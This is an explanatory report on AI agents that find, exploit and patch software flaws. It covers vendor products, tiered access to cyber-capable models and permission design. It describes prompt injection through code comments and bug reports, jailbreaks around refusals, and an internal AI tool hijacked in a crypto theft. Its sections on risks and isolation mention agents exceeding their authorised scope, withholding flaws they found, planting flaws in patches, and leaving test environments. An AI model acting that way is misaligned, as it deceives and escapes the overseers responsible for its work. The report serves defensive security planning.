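# AI security agents that patch and AI security agents that probe the same systems

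## Why finding and fixing flaws take the same skills

Much of software security consists of finding mistakes in code and fixing them before someone exploits them. Since 2024, AI systems built on large language models have done a growing share of this work, and companies now sell agents that search an organisation's code for flaws, confirm that the flaws are real and write fixes. An attacker needs most of the same abilities as these agents.

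### Terms

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone do what the software should not allow. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the word more broadly in its glossary, where the *vulnerability* entry has more than a dozen definitions, several of which cover weak procedures and controls as well as code. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers, so they have no fix ready when an attack comes. NIST's *zero day attack* entry also covers flaws in hardware.

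An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to gain something, such as control of a machine. A proof of vulnerability is an input that shows a flaw is real, for example by crashing the program, without doing further harm. Security companies often call both a "proof of concept", but the difference matters a good deal when an AI system produces them. A patch is a change to the code meant to remove a vulnerability. It may be a stopgap, since, according to NIST's *patch* entry, developers often find a better solution in time for the next release.

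An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and running in a loop. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, contrast it with a bare model, which takes one prompt and returns one answer. An agent looks at the state of its task, chooses an action such as running a scanner or editing a file, carries it out, and reasons over the result before choosing the next. A patching agent is assigned to write and test fixes, while a probing agent is assigned to look for flaws and show that they can be exploited. The same underlying model can do both jobs.

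### From flaw to fix

Finding and fixing flaws both start with learning which parts of a program take in outside data, what the program trusts and what it protects. Codex Security, an agent from OpenAI, records this in a "threat model" that the customer's team can correct. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a model from their own company, Anthropic, rank every file in a project from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that parses raw data from the internet might get a 5. An intruder would want the same ranking. A defender who owns a private program has the advantage of holding its source code and knowing how it runs in practice, while an outsider may have only the finished product. That advantage mostly disappears with open-source software.

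The next step is to suspect a specific flaw, such as a loop that might run too far or a check that might be missing. A common way to do this is to take a flaw that maintainers have already fixed and look for a similar mistake nearby. Google Project Zero (2024), Google's team that hunts for zero-days, judged this method efficient for attackers and built an agent to do it for defenders. Both sides use the same skill, but an attacker can stop at one usable flaw, while a defender wants to find them all.

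Reproducing a suspected flaw provides evidence that it is real. The agent builds the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep its actions away from other systems, and tries inputs until the program misbehaves or the suspicion proves wrong. The two jobs then begin to differ, because a repair usually requires only a crash with a known cause, while an attacker must still turn the crash into an exploit that works on someone else's machine despite any protections running there.

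To judge how severe a flaw is, a defender has to think through the attack, working out whether an outsider can reach the faulty code and what the outsider would gain. Some products also carry out the attack. According to Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed*, Google's patching product, CodeMender, builds and runs a proof-of-concept exploit in an environment that the customer manages, and treats the flaw as verified if the exploit succeeds. Defenders use these judgments of severity to decide what to repair first. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code*, quotes a security director at Vanta whose team told Anthropic's scanning product to concentrate on what external users can reach. After that, its findings matched the team's own priorities.

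A patch has to remove the cause of a flaw without changing anything else the program does. Writing one therefore takes some understanding of what the code is for, which an attacker doesn't need. Attackers do read patches once they are public, because they can use a patch to find the flaw it removes.

Testing a patch is partly a matter of probing the system again. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes how this works at OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that runs open-source programs on large numbers of generated inputs, a technique known as fuzzing. When OSS-Fuzz finds a crash, it passes the details to CodeMender. The resulting patch must compile, stop the crash and pass the project's functional tests in an isolated environment, and for now a Google engineer also reads it. A careful tester would also try variations on the crashing input, as an attacker would.

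Release is mostly the defender's burden because maintainers have to accept and publish the patch, and users have to install it. An attacker only has to exploit the flaw before they finish. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), an announcement of security tools, says that finding flaws used to be the scarce skill, but patching is now the bottleneck because defenders have more findings than they can handle.

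### A program that trusts a length field

A simplified version of the example in *CWE-130*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, shows how these stages depend on one another. A program receives messages over a network. Each message gives the length of its text, followed by the text itself. The program stores the message in a block of memory just large enough to hold it, then copies the text into a work area with room for 8,000 characters, stopping when it has copied the stated number of characters. It never checks the stated length against the amount of text that arrived.

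A sender who states a message's length correctly causes no trouble. But if a message announces 5,000 characters and carries only ten, the program reads past the end of the message into whatever lies next in memory.

Suppose a tester suspects that a program copies data without checking a message's stated length. The tester builds a message whose stated length does not match its data and sends it to a copy of the program in a sandbox. If the program crashes, or a memory-checking tool halts it at the first character beyond the end of the data, the message is a proof of vulnerability. The patch makes the program compare the stated length with the data received before copying, and reject the message if the two do not match. The tester sends the same message again, and the program should reject it and keep running. The project keeps the message as a regression test, which runs after every later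 change to the code and fails if someone accidentally removes the check.

Without the bad message, a patching agent can only guess whether its fix works. It might add a check that the stated length does not exceed 8,000, the size of the work area. The code would look safer, and a hurried reviewer might accept it, but the message that states a length of 5,000 characters and carries only ten would still get through. Running that message against the patched code would reveal the mistake. The agent also needs to test ordinary messages, because a patch that rejected everything would stop the crash too.

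Heartbleed was a flaw in widely used encryption software. The software relied on a length that did not match the data, so it gave away memory that could include private cryptographic keys. The flaw went undiscovered for nearly two and a half years, until spring 2014, and by then it had exposed an estimated half a million secure servers, according to DARPA (2016), the US defence research agency. Proving that such a flaw exists takes much the same input as exploiting it. The difference is whose server receives the input and what the sender does with the reply.

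For most flaws, getting from a crash to a break-in takes further work, and a model can be good at the early stages and poor at the last. Anthropic rated its Claude Opus 4.6 far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and in a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, the model produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, they got 181 working exploits. They had not trained the new model for this, and attributed the increase to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made it better at patching. An organisation that picks a model because it patches well and exploits badly should therefore not expect the next version to be as bad at exploiting.

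### From the Cyber Grand Challenge to the products of 2026

Programs were finding and patching flaws while probing their opponents long before language-model agents existed. In the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, held in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, seven programs from different teams played capture the flag, a security contest in which players normally prove a break-in by retrieving a secret string from a target system. The organisers had written software for the contest that nobody had analysed before and hidden flaws in it. Each program had to find and patch flaws within seconds while searching for ones its opponents had not yet patched.

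The contest lasted almost ten hours according to DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), and more than eight according to the agency's account from the following day. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure, won the first prize of $2 million and an invitation to play against humans at the DEF CON hacker conference. Mike Walker, who ran the programme, said beforehand that any finish above last place would be shocking. The event showed that automatic attack and repair could run at machine speed on one network, but the software on that network was made for the contest by people who knew what flaws it contained.

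Language-model agents began finding flaws in ordinary software in 2024. In early October, Big Sleep, an agent that Project Zero built with Google DeepMind, found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The Google researchers got the idea of testing SQLite from a team in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which had found a different flaw there a few months earlier. They gave the agent recent changes to the SQLite code and asked it to look for related mistakes that might remain. The agent's first test input relied on an extension missing from that build, so the test failed. The agent found a substitute among SQLite's own components, adjusted the input, crashed the program and wrote up the cause. Its explanation became much clearer once it had a crash to explain. The maintainers fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release.

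The researchers then tried to rediscover the flaw by fuzzing, but failed after 150 CPU-hours. Even so, Google Project Zero called the results highly experimental and thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably do at least as well. Google's *A summer of security* reports that by the summer of 2025 the Big Sleep agent had used the company's threat intelligence to find another SQLite flaw, this one known only to attackers.

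Big Sleep looks for flaws, while Google's CodeMender, announced in October 2025, was designed to repair them as well (The Hacker News, 2025). CodeMender fixes newly found flaws and rewrites existing code so that whole classes of mistake cannot recur. Google has offered it to customers as a managed service since July 2026, according to Poireault's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* (2026). The reasoning happens in Google's cloud, while compilation, tests and trial exploits run on the customer's own machines.

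OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* presented an "agentic security researcher" on 30 October 2025, and the company renamed it Codex Security in March 2026. It drafts a threat model, searches for flaws, tries to confirm them in a sandbox and proposes patches. By June 2026 it had scanned more than 30 million commits, or recorded code changes, across more than 30,000 codebases. OpenAI reported that human reviewers had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed and that an automatic process had marked over 500,000. The larger figure depends on software correctly judging that a flaw has been fixed.

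Anthropic launched its competitor, Claude Code Security, in February 2026 with *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026), and opened a public beta of the service, now called Claude Security, in April. The service tries to prove or disprove each finding before showing it to the customer, and Anthropic restricts its access to the code repository it has been invited into. Since October, it has also regularly scanned new changes, marked findings as fixed when patches arrive and reopened them if the flaws return. Its scans use Claude Mythos models, and Anthropic's *Claude Security* page says customers don't need to join the company's verification programme to get these scans. They receive findings and suggested patches without direct access to the model's full offensive abilities.

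CodeMender, Codex Security and Claude Security each combine finding and fixing flaws, but leave it to a human to accept a patch. The largest published run also combined the two tasks. In OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026), a single pipeline found flaws in the Linux kernel, assessed whether they were exploitable and wrote patches. One run validated 948 flaws that could let a user with limited rights gain greater control of a machine, at a cost of $1.2 million in model use. Eight days later, OpenAI presented two separate products, Daybreak Red Team, which automates intrusion tests, and Daybreak Defense Factory, which speeds up the preparation of fixes (Le Monde Informatique, *Cybersécurité : OpenAI enrichit Daybreak de deux outils d’IA pour traquer les failles*, 2026).

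### Three ways it can go wrong

Whoever runs such an agent gives it source code, test machines and often credentials, in addition to the ability to attack. That person may misuse it by attacking other people's systems, or by keeping the exploit and not patching the flaw. To limit this risk, developers verify users before granting them higher access tiers, and Anthropic first released Mythos Preview only to selected partners and open-source developers, under the name Project Glasswing.

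An outsider may also hijack the agent through prompt injection. The agent's work is largely reading code comments, bug reports and documentation that strangers may have written, and it may follow instructions planted there. Verifying the user doesn't prevent this, because the user may be honest.

The model may also misbehave without being prompted. It could exceed its authorised scope, which is the set of systems it may touch and actions it may take. It could also withhold a flaw it has found, or write a patch that contains a new one. Tight permissions limit the damage when an agent is hijacked or exceeds its scope, but they cannot reveal a finding that the agent never reported. After reviewing 100 papers on security agents, Nie and colleagues concluded that researchers had learned to make agents that act, but had yet to limit what those agents may do and make their conduct auditable.

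## Deciding who may use an agent that can attack

The same agent can help an attacker or a defender, so its developer has to decide who can use it and what it will do for them. There are five main options, and the large developers combine several.

### Five ways to restrict a capable model

A developer can refuse risky requests from everyone. Anthropic comes close to this with the models it sells to the public. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its safeguards block most cyber work, and the company is still trying to keep them from interfering with ordinary secure coding. With blanket refusals, the developer doesn't need to know who the user is, and an attacker who steals an account gains little. But these refusals also block defenders, because a request to show that a flaw is exploitable looks much the same from a system's owner as from an intruder.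 By August 2026, many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

Developers can also verify users and relax the refusals for those who pass. Defenders then get more out of a strong model, but their accounts become worth stealing, and someone whose identity and security job are real may still misuse it. OpenAI tells applicants in its *Request Daybreak Access* form that it does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

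A developer can also train a separate security model, improving specialised skills and reducing refusals without changing the model that everybody else uses. But if a thief or dishonest customer gains access to the security model, it will refuse few of their requests.

Limiting a model to chosen partners gives the developer more control, since it can deal with each partner directly. Everyone else has to wait, and the developer ends up choosing whose software gets attention first.

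All these restrictions work best while the model stays on servers the developer controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and a little further training can undo its refusals, as Zhuo, Ding and colleagues point out in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026). Developers who remove attack material from the training data hope for a more lasting effect, because the model never learns from that material. But defenders need much of the same knowledge.

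### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

OpenAI verifies users and trains separate models. On 10 August 2026, it announced two access tiers for its security programme, Daybreak, in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*.

When an ordinary customer asked GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general model at the time, for help with a security task, screening software outside the model could block the request, or the model could refuse it because of its training. Daybreak Blue gives customers general-purpose models without this screening for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking patches. Daybreak Red gives them models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security work, and this training also makes the models refuse less.

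Individuals and organisations that do authorised work can use either tier once OpenAI approves them. OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with Blue. Red is for people whose authorised work includes advanced vulnerability research, exploit development or red teaming, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. According to OpenAI's *Frontier intelligence for cybersecurity*, Red has additional verification and access controls.

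Applicants prove their identity, describe their intended professional use and agree to answer further questions, even after admission. They also accept restrictions on use and sign legal attestations. Since 1 September 2026, individual accounts have needed a hardware security key, a physical device that prevents someone from signing in with a stolen password alone. OpenAI monitors what customers do, which gives it some chance of catching a person who passed the checks honestly and misused the model later. It is harder to tell from outside whether a customer has the system owner's permission for a particular test, so OpenAI probably relies heavily on the attestation for that.

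OpenAI built an internal test to measure the effect of the tiers. It counts how often a model complies with advanced security requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

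Blue makes almost no difference to requests of this kind, so a team that needs working exploits will get little from it. Any benefit must be in more routine defensive work, which this test doesn't measure. The jump between the two Cyber models was a response to complaints from researchers who kept getting refusals even after OpenAI had approved them. The figures measure how willing a model is to do the work, and a model that completes a request may still produce a bad exploit.

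A place in Red does not guarantee access to the newest model. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released the model on 5 November 2026, it admitted only selected Red customers and promised the rest access over the following weeks. By default, customers who connect their own software to the model must do so from approved networks, which makes stolen credentials less useful elsewhere. On the same day, OpenAI began opening the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Red customer and announced a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* also describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, which adds protection if a verified user gives it a careless instruction.

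Google similarly lets vetted defenders in its Fairwind Program use its leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, without the usual cyber guardrails, as Shao reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026).

### Whether the tiers separate abilities or permissions

OpenAI could protect the public just by withholding the specialised model if the general model lacked the same skills. If the general model has them too, protecting the public depends on its refusals and screening working.

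OpenAI's own results from August are mixed. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can turn known flaws into working exploits, and on an internal test of finding new flaws and judging their severity. Sol did better on another internal test, which measures how well agents find and report flaws. OpenAI attributes that result to the specialised model's shorter, less detailed reports, so it is weak evidence about skill at attacking.

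ExploitBench is a more informative test. The agent must turn a flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into a full exploit. ExploitBench leaves more of the browser's protections on than ExploitGym does and gives the agent less information about the flaw. Under the standard limit of 300 turns, Sol with Blue access performed best and used fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes. When OpenAI allowed 600 turns, the gap between the two models narrowed.

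The model that turned down 98% of advanced requests through Blue also came out ahead on one of the harder exploit tests, so it had the skill and, in that setting, was willing to use it. Its willingness may have differed because the two tests word their requests differently. The ability scores show no gap close to the one between 2% and 95%, which suggests that much of the split between Blue and Red comes from what a model agrees to do.

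The special training seems to help. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of SpecterOps, a security firm with early access, said GPT-5.6-Cyber reasoned more accurately about the constraints on real exploits and took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved in weeks. Atkinson was a customer OpenAI chose to quote, and he was comparing the model with earlier ones.

The evidence on GPT-6 Cyber is better because an outside laboratory, Irregular, tested it. OpenAI says the model beats the general GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks. Riley reports that Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. OpenAI places both models in the highest cyber category of its Preparedness Framework, its system for grading dangerous capabilities.

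Resisting jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusals, therefore matters a great deal for the general model. OpenAI reports in its safety overview for Astra that the model resists them significantly better than Sol did, including over longer exchanges. OpenAI also trained Astra so that the company can make refusals stricter for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. This lets OpenAI reduce a user's permissions as well as extend them, but it depends on flagging the right users.

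The Next Web made a related criticism in August that the Preparedness Framework governs capability but not who gets access, and access was what had changed that week. Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber were both rated High, one step below the top, although one completed 1.5% of the advanced requests and the other 95%. The rating may fairly describe what the two models could do, but a customer or regulator can't tell from it how hard it is for a user to get at those abilities.

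### Anthropic's partners and its verification programme

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) argued that abilities like the model's would soon spread to people with no commitment to using them safely, and that defenders needed a head start. The company had no plans to release the model generally, and intended to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model.

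When Anthropic later announced that it was enlarging the project, it said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release of models with these abilities. Such safeguards are difficult to build because they must be precise enough to stop an attack without also stopping a defender who is testing for one.

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic replaced this arrangement with an expanded Cyber Verification Program and moved the Glasswing members into its highest tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules.

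| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised intrusion tests, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

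Anthropic provides the same Claude models in every tier and adjusts only the safeguards around them. The tiers are designed to differ in what customers are permitted to do, whereas OpenAI's Red customers get a differently trained model.

Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company's own red team applying for Red Team Access must show that the company has a real security programme, for example with a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty (a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for at least a year. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide evidence of its skill. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability.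 Smaller firms with neither can submit several weaker pieces of evidence, including two certified testers and a recent report or client reference.

Red Team customers must also attest to background checks, phishing-resistant sign-in, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic generally keeps their data to check for misuse. It forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier, and can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

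Verification can be quick. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon, under an earlier version of the programme. For an honest researcher, that delay is a minor inconvenience. But a quick decision gives reviewers little time to notice a false identity, which is a reason to keep exploit development in a tier with slower reviews.

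The US government has also taken part in these decisions, and Anthropic reviews every Specialized application with it. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), a June executive order had called for a voluntary framework, but that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

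### Removing attack material from training

The Chinese laboratory Moonshot planned to let anyone download its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. It would not be able to verify those users or cut them off later, so it removed cyberattack material from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

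The removal lowered the model's score by nine and a half points, but it still scored 48 points above its predecessor, so an attacker choosing between the two would take the new one. Zhuo and colleagues had argued in February 2026 that many attacks depend on general skill at writing code and reasoning about systems, which remains after a developer deletes the explicit examples. An agent with tools can also look up missing information while it works. Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview is consistent with this argument, since the model's exploit skills came from general improvement.

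A single test score can't show how much the removal helps. It may matter more for rare techniques that a model would struggle to work out, and a developer that releases its weights has few other safeguards that still work after someone downloads the model. But an attacker with suitable data could try to teach the material back, and defenders who run the model on their own machines also get the weaker version.

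### Whether attack agents should stay in a test range

Zhuo and colleagues want developers to build agents that are good at attacking and to keep them confined. They argue that skilled labour used to be scarce, so attackers saved tailored exploits for valuable targets. An agent, however, can try thousands of neglected systems at little extra cost, and its owner can profit even if most attempts fail. Zhuo and colleagues therefore think defenders need to know how such attacks will unfold, and can learn this only with agents that attack.

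One proposal is for developers to test each version of an attack agent and use the results to decide where it may run. The agents would work only in audited cyber ranges, which are replicas of real systems cut off from the public internet, with tamper-evident logs of every action. Developers would use the agents' findings to suggest patches, write regression tests, and train or supervise separate agents that only detect, diagnose and repair flaws. They could release these defence-only agents widely.

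This approach is attractive because the public would get repairs without getting the attacking agent. But a defence-only agent that detects and diagnoses flaws well would save an intruder much of the work, even if it refused to write the exploit. In their position paper, Zhuo and colleagues report no experiment in which a defence-only agent stayed good at repair without being useful to an attacker. The agent's findings also need guarding, because a regression test would show attackers how to trigger the flaw if they got it before users had installed the fix.

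The proposal also needs someone to decide who may use the agents. Zhuo and colleagues criticise access controls for failing once models become widely available, but they acknowledge that keeping expert attack skills in responsible hands is difficult and suggest system-level access control as one possible solution. Large organisations can also afford faithful replicas more easily than small ones.

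Some commercial arrangements already prevent customers from using a model's ability to attack, even though the model still has it. Under Anthropic's rules for managed services, an approved security firm may use Claude on a client's behalf, but the client receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, and never prompts the model or sees its raw output. Claude Security separates its customers from the model in a similar way. The separation depends on the firm that operates the agent. For most organisations that need their software repaired, such an arrangement is more practical than waiting for an agent that can only defend.

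### Small defenders and open models

In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (2026), O'Shei agrees that restricted access gives vetted defenders a head start, but argues that it mainly protects companies that can afford the compliance work. Those companies depend on open-source projects without security budgets, whose maintainers have to deal with what other people's automated discovery tools find.

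The developers have partly answered this. In June 2026 OpenAI argued that advanced defensive abilities should not be concentrated in a few hands, and it has since committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months. Local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can register interest. Anthropic lets individual maintainers apply for Defense Access, and they can use its general models to review code or patch known issues without verification. But individuals cannot get Red Team Access, so a lone researcher who develops exploits has to join or form an organisation to get it.

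Money and eligibility don't give maintainers more time to read reports. OpenAI's Patch the Planet project, run with the security firm Trail of Bits, tries to help by having experts check findings and prepare patches before maintainers see them. It lists 65 open-source projects under review and 661 patches, of which maintainers have accepted 458. This helps those projects, but they are a very small part of the open-source software in use, and O'Shei's objection still holds for most of the rest.

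Zhuo and colleagues make the more fundamental objection that gating stops mattering once attackers can download a comparable model, or once a restricted model leaks or someone independently builds its equal. OpenAI's answer is that gating is meant to create a delay. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) describes a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen systems before advanced attack abilities become widely available. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) suggests that this window lasts about half a year. If that estimate is right, gating a new model protects users only if defenders find the same flaws the model can find, and users install the fixes, within that time.

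## Setting what the agent may read, run and change

After a developer approves an organisation, the organisation must decide what its agents can access. The usual rule is least privilege, which gives a user or program only the access its task needs. This is harder to apply to a security agent than to most software because nobody knows in advance which file contains the flaw.

Published advice conflicts on how much work to give AI agents. In May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) issued joint guidance on AI agents with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies recommend never giving agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, according to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance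 on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026). Searching a company's own code for unknown flaws hardly fits that description. OpenAI, by contrast, is urging organisations to automate more of their security work within months, as Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Cyber Defenders Need to Move at ‘Turbo Speed’* reports.

A company that runs security agents anyway can follow the rest of the agencies' advice. AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* quotes their advice to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices mature. OpenAI advises its Daybreak customers to isolate the agent, review actions that need elevated permissions before they run, and write down which systems and actions are in scope. It also tells them to enforce that scope with permission profiles, which are rules on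 file and network access that the software around the model applies. A scope written only in the prompt depends on the model following it.

### Which code it may read

Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, lets users set permissions folder by folder. Daniel Vaughan's *Running Codex Safely* (2026) explains that a profile can deny the agent even read access to files that hold passwords and keys. An agent that has never read a password can't leak it, whoever is giving the instructions. This restriction hardly limits the agent's work, since finding a flaw in a program seldom requires the real password.

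Hiding source code limits an agent more. Cloudflare, which runs a large content delivery network, built a system that searched 128 of its repositories for flaws. According to Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), an agent confined to one repository cannot see how other programs use that code, and a surprising number of flaws appear where programs interact. When the system finds a flaw, it therefore traces it into the repositories that depend on the faulty code and starts new searches there. Another agent reads internal documents, tickets and configuration to judge whether an attacker could reach the flaw in production.

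An agent that lacks this context also raises false alarms. *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models*, by Guillardoy and Nickels at the identity company Okta, reports that models regularly overrated their findings, for example by treating code as exposed to the internet when it was not. Broad access to source code is therefore easier to justify than broad access to secrets, provided the agent has no way to send the code elsewhere.

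### Where it runs code and whether it can go online

OpenAI tells Daybreak customers to keep security work away from sensitive production systems and the open internet, and to test the sandbox's boundaries regularly. It follows a stricter version of these practices in its Defense Factory, an internal operation in which agents continuously find and fix flaws. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes creating a new environment for each run and then discarding it, so that one run cannot contaminate the next. Isolation guards against trial exploits damaging real services and against models leaving their test environments, as some did in 2026.

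Building realistic copies of a system takes work. An agent can't reproduce a flaw if the copy lacks the right services or settings, and OpenAI found that setting up environments held back its validation. It began with a few services that it could run repeatedly, and learned to distinguish flaws that did not reproduce from tests that could not run properly. The agents eventually reproduced 19.5% of findings in a running system, and the false-positive rate after this step was 0.81%.

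Cloudflare's agents write requests for what they lack to a "wishlist", and when a human supplies the missing item, the system runs the task again. The agents had written to it 25,472 times by June 2026, and one request was for a machine running the FreeBSD operating system. This is slower than granting wide access at the start, but the people who supply access can see what each task needs. Cloudflare also says its largest improvement in quality came from giving the searching agents a sandbox where they could crash programs, so isolation can make an agent more useful as well as safer.

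According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, the agent has no internet access by default, and the operating system enforces the sandbox. In its own deployment, OpenAI lets the agent contact expected destinations, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. These limits make it harder for a hijacked agent to send code out and reduce how much text from strangers reaches it, but they cause delays when a task needs a new site.

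Daniel Vaughan suggests a simpler arrangement for developers working on their own machines. They can install the outside packages a program needs while the network is on, then turn the network off before starting the agent. A malicious package could still arrive during installation. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Profiles* (2026) describes another compromise, in which the agent searches an index of web pages maintained by OpenAI instead of the live web, so it encounters fewer planted instructions. But the index may lack a security notice published that morning.

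### Which credentials it holds and for how long

Some tasks need credentials, such as a token that lets the agent submit a patch. OpenAI's Defense Factory manages secrets and policies centrally. Datadog, a monitoring company, gives low-privilege tokens by default to the automated jobs that build and test its code. It also requires both humans and bots to sign their code changes cryptographically.

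An agent also needs its own identity. If it works under an engineer's login, it inherits all of the engineer's permissions, and investigators can't easily tell which of the two took an action. The joint government guidance covers both problems, since privilege and accountability are among the five risk areas TechInformed lists from it. OpenAI's open letter on cyber defence also calls for traceable and accountable agent identities, according to SOCRadar.

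Discarding an environment removes any secrets stored there, but a copied token keeps working until it expires or someone revokes it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that leaked credentials were among the weaknesses behind the 2026 breach. Short token lifetimes limit this danger but complicate long jobs. Cloudflare's longest scan ran for just over 14 hours, so a trusted service would have to renew a one-hour token many times.

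### How a trusted tool turns against its owner

An agent acts with the permissions its owner gave it, and anyone who can direct the agent can use those permissions. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads while working. An attacker with stolen access signs in as a legitimate user, or takes over that user's computer, and instructs the agent directly. A filter for planted text doesn't stop the second method because the instructions come from the legitimate user's account.

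Chu (2026) makes this argument more generally in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. Chu divides an agent system into seven layers, including memory, tools and coordination with other agents, and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. A malicious document might alter an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. A compromised helper agent might pass harmful instructions to others that trust it. Discarding the agent's state after each run helps with the altered memory but does little about the compromised helper.

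Attackers used stolen access to take about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026). The FBI blamed a North Korean group, which North Korea denied. In June, an engineer on the team that ran the exchange's wallets had downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but by then the attackers knew who worked on the wallets.

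*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the later stages of the attack, based on Binance's own report. In September the attackers interviewed a second engineer for a fake job and persuaded the engineer to open a malicious "assignment" on a work computer. On 20 October they used that computer to reach an internal AI tool, and used the tool to compromise the machines of two wallet engineers. One machine held a token for deploying software. Nine days later, the attackers used credentials stolen from that machine to launch the theft from the other engineer's computer.

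Ori Segal, chief executive of the security firm Cybore, argues that the AI tool was the only new element in the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he describes the other steps, including the use of an over-broad deployment permission, as classic methods that needed no model. Binance emphasises the attackers' skill, citing malware that its security software missed and an advanced way of authorising transactions. Neither needed AI, so Segal's narrower claim holds up well against Binance's account.

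The case is a warning about permissions more than about models. If the tool had been unable to affect other engineers' machines, the attackers would have needed another route, which they might have found. A deployment token that expired after a day might have been useless by 29 October, unless the attackers could still get a new one from the same machine. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. A hijacked security agent could do more harm than an ordinary office tool because it may also hold details of the company's flaws and how to exploit them.

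### Separate identities for probing and patching

One way to limit the harm from a hijacked agent is to give the probing and patching agents separate identities. The probing agent can read the code and attack a copy of the system but cannot write to the codebase, so someone who hijacks it has no direct way to plant code. The patching agent can propose changes but cannot reach live targets, so a hijacker cannot use it to attack them.

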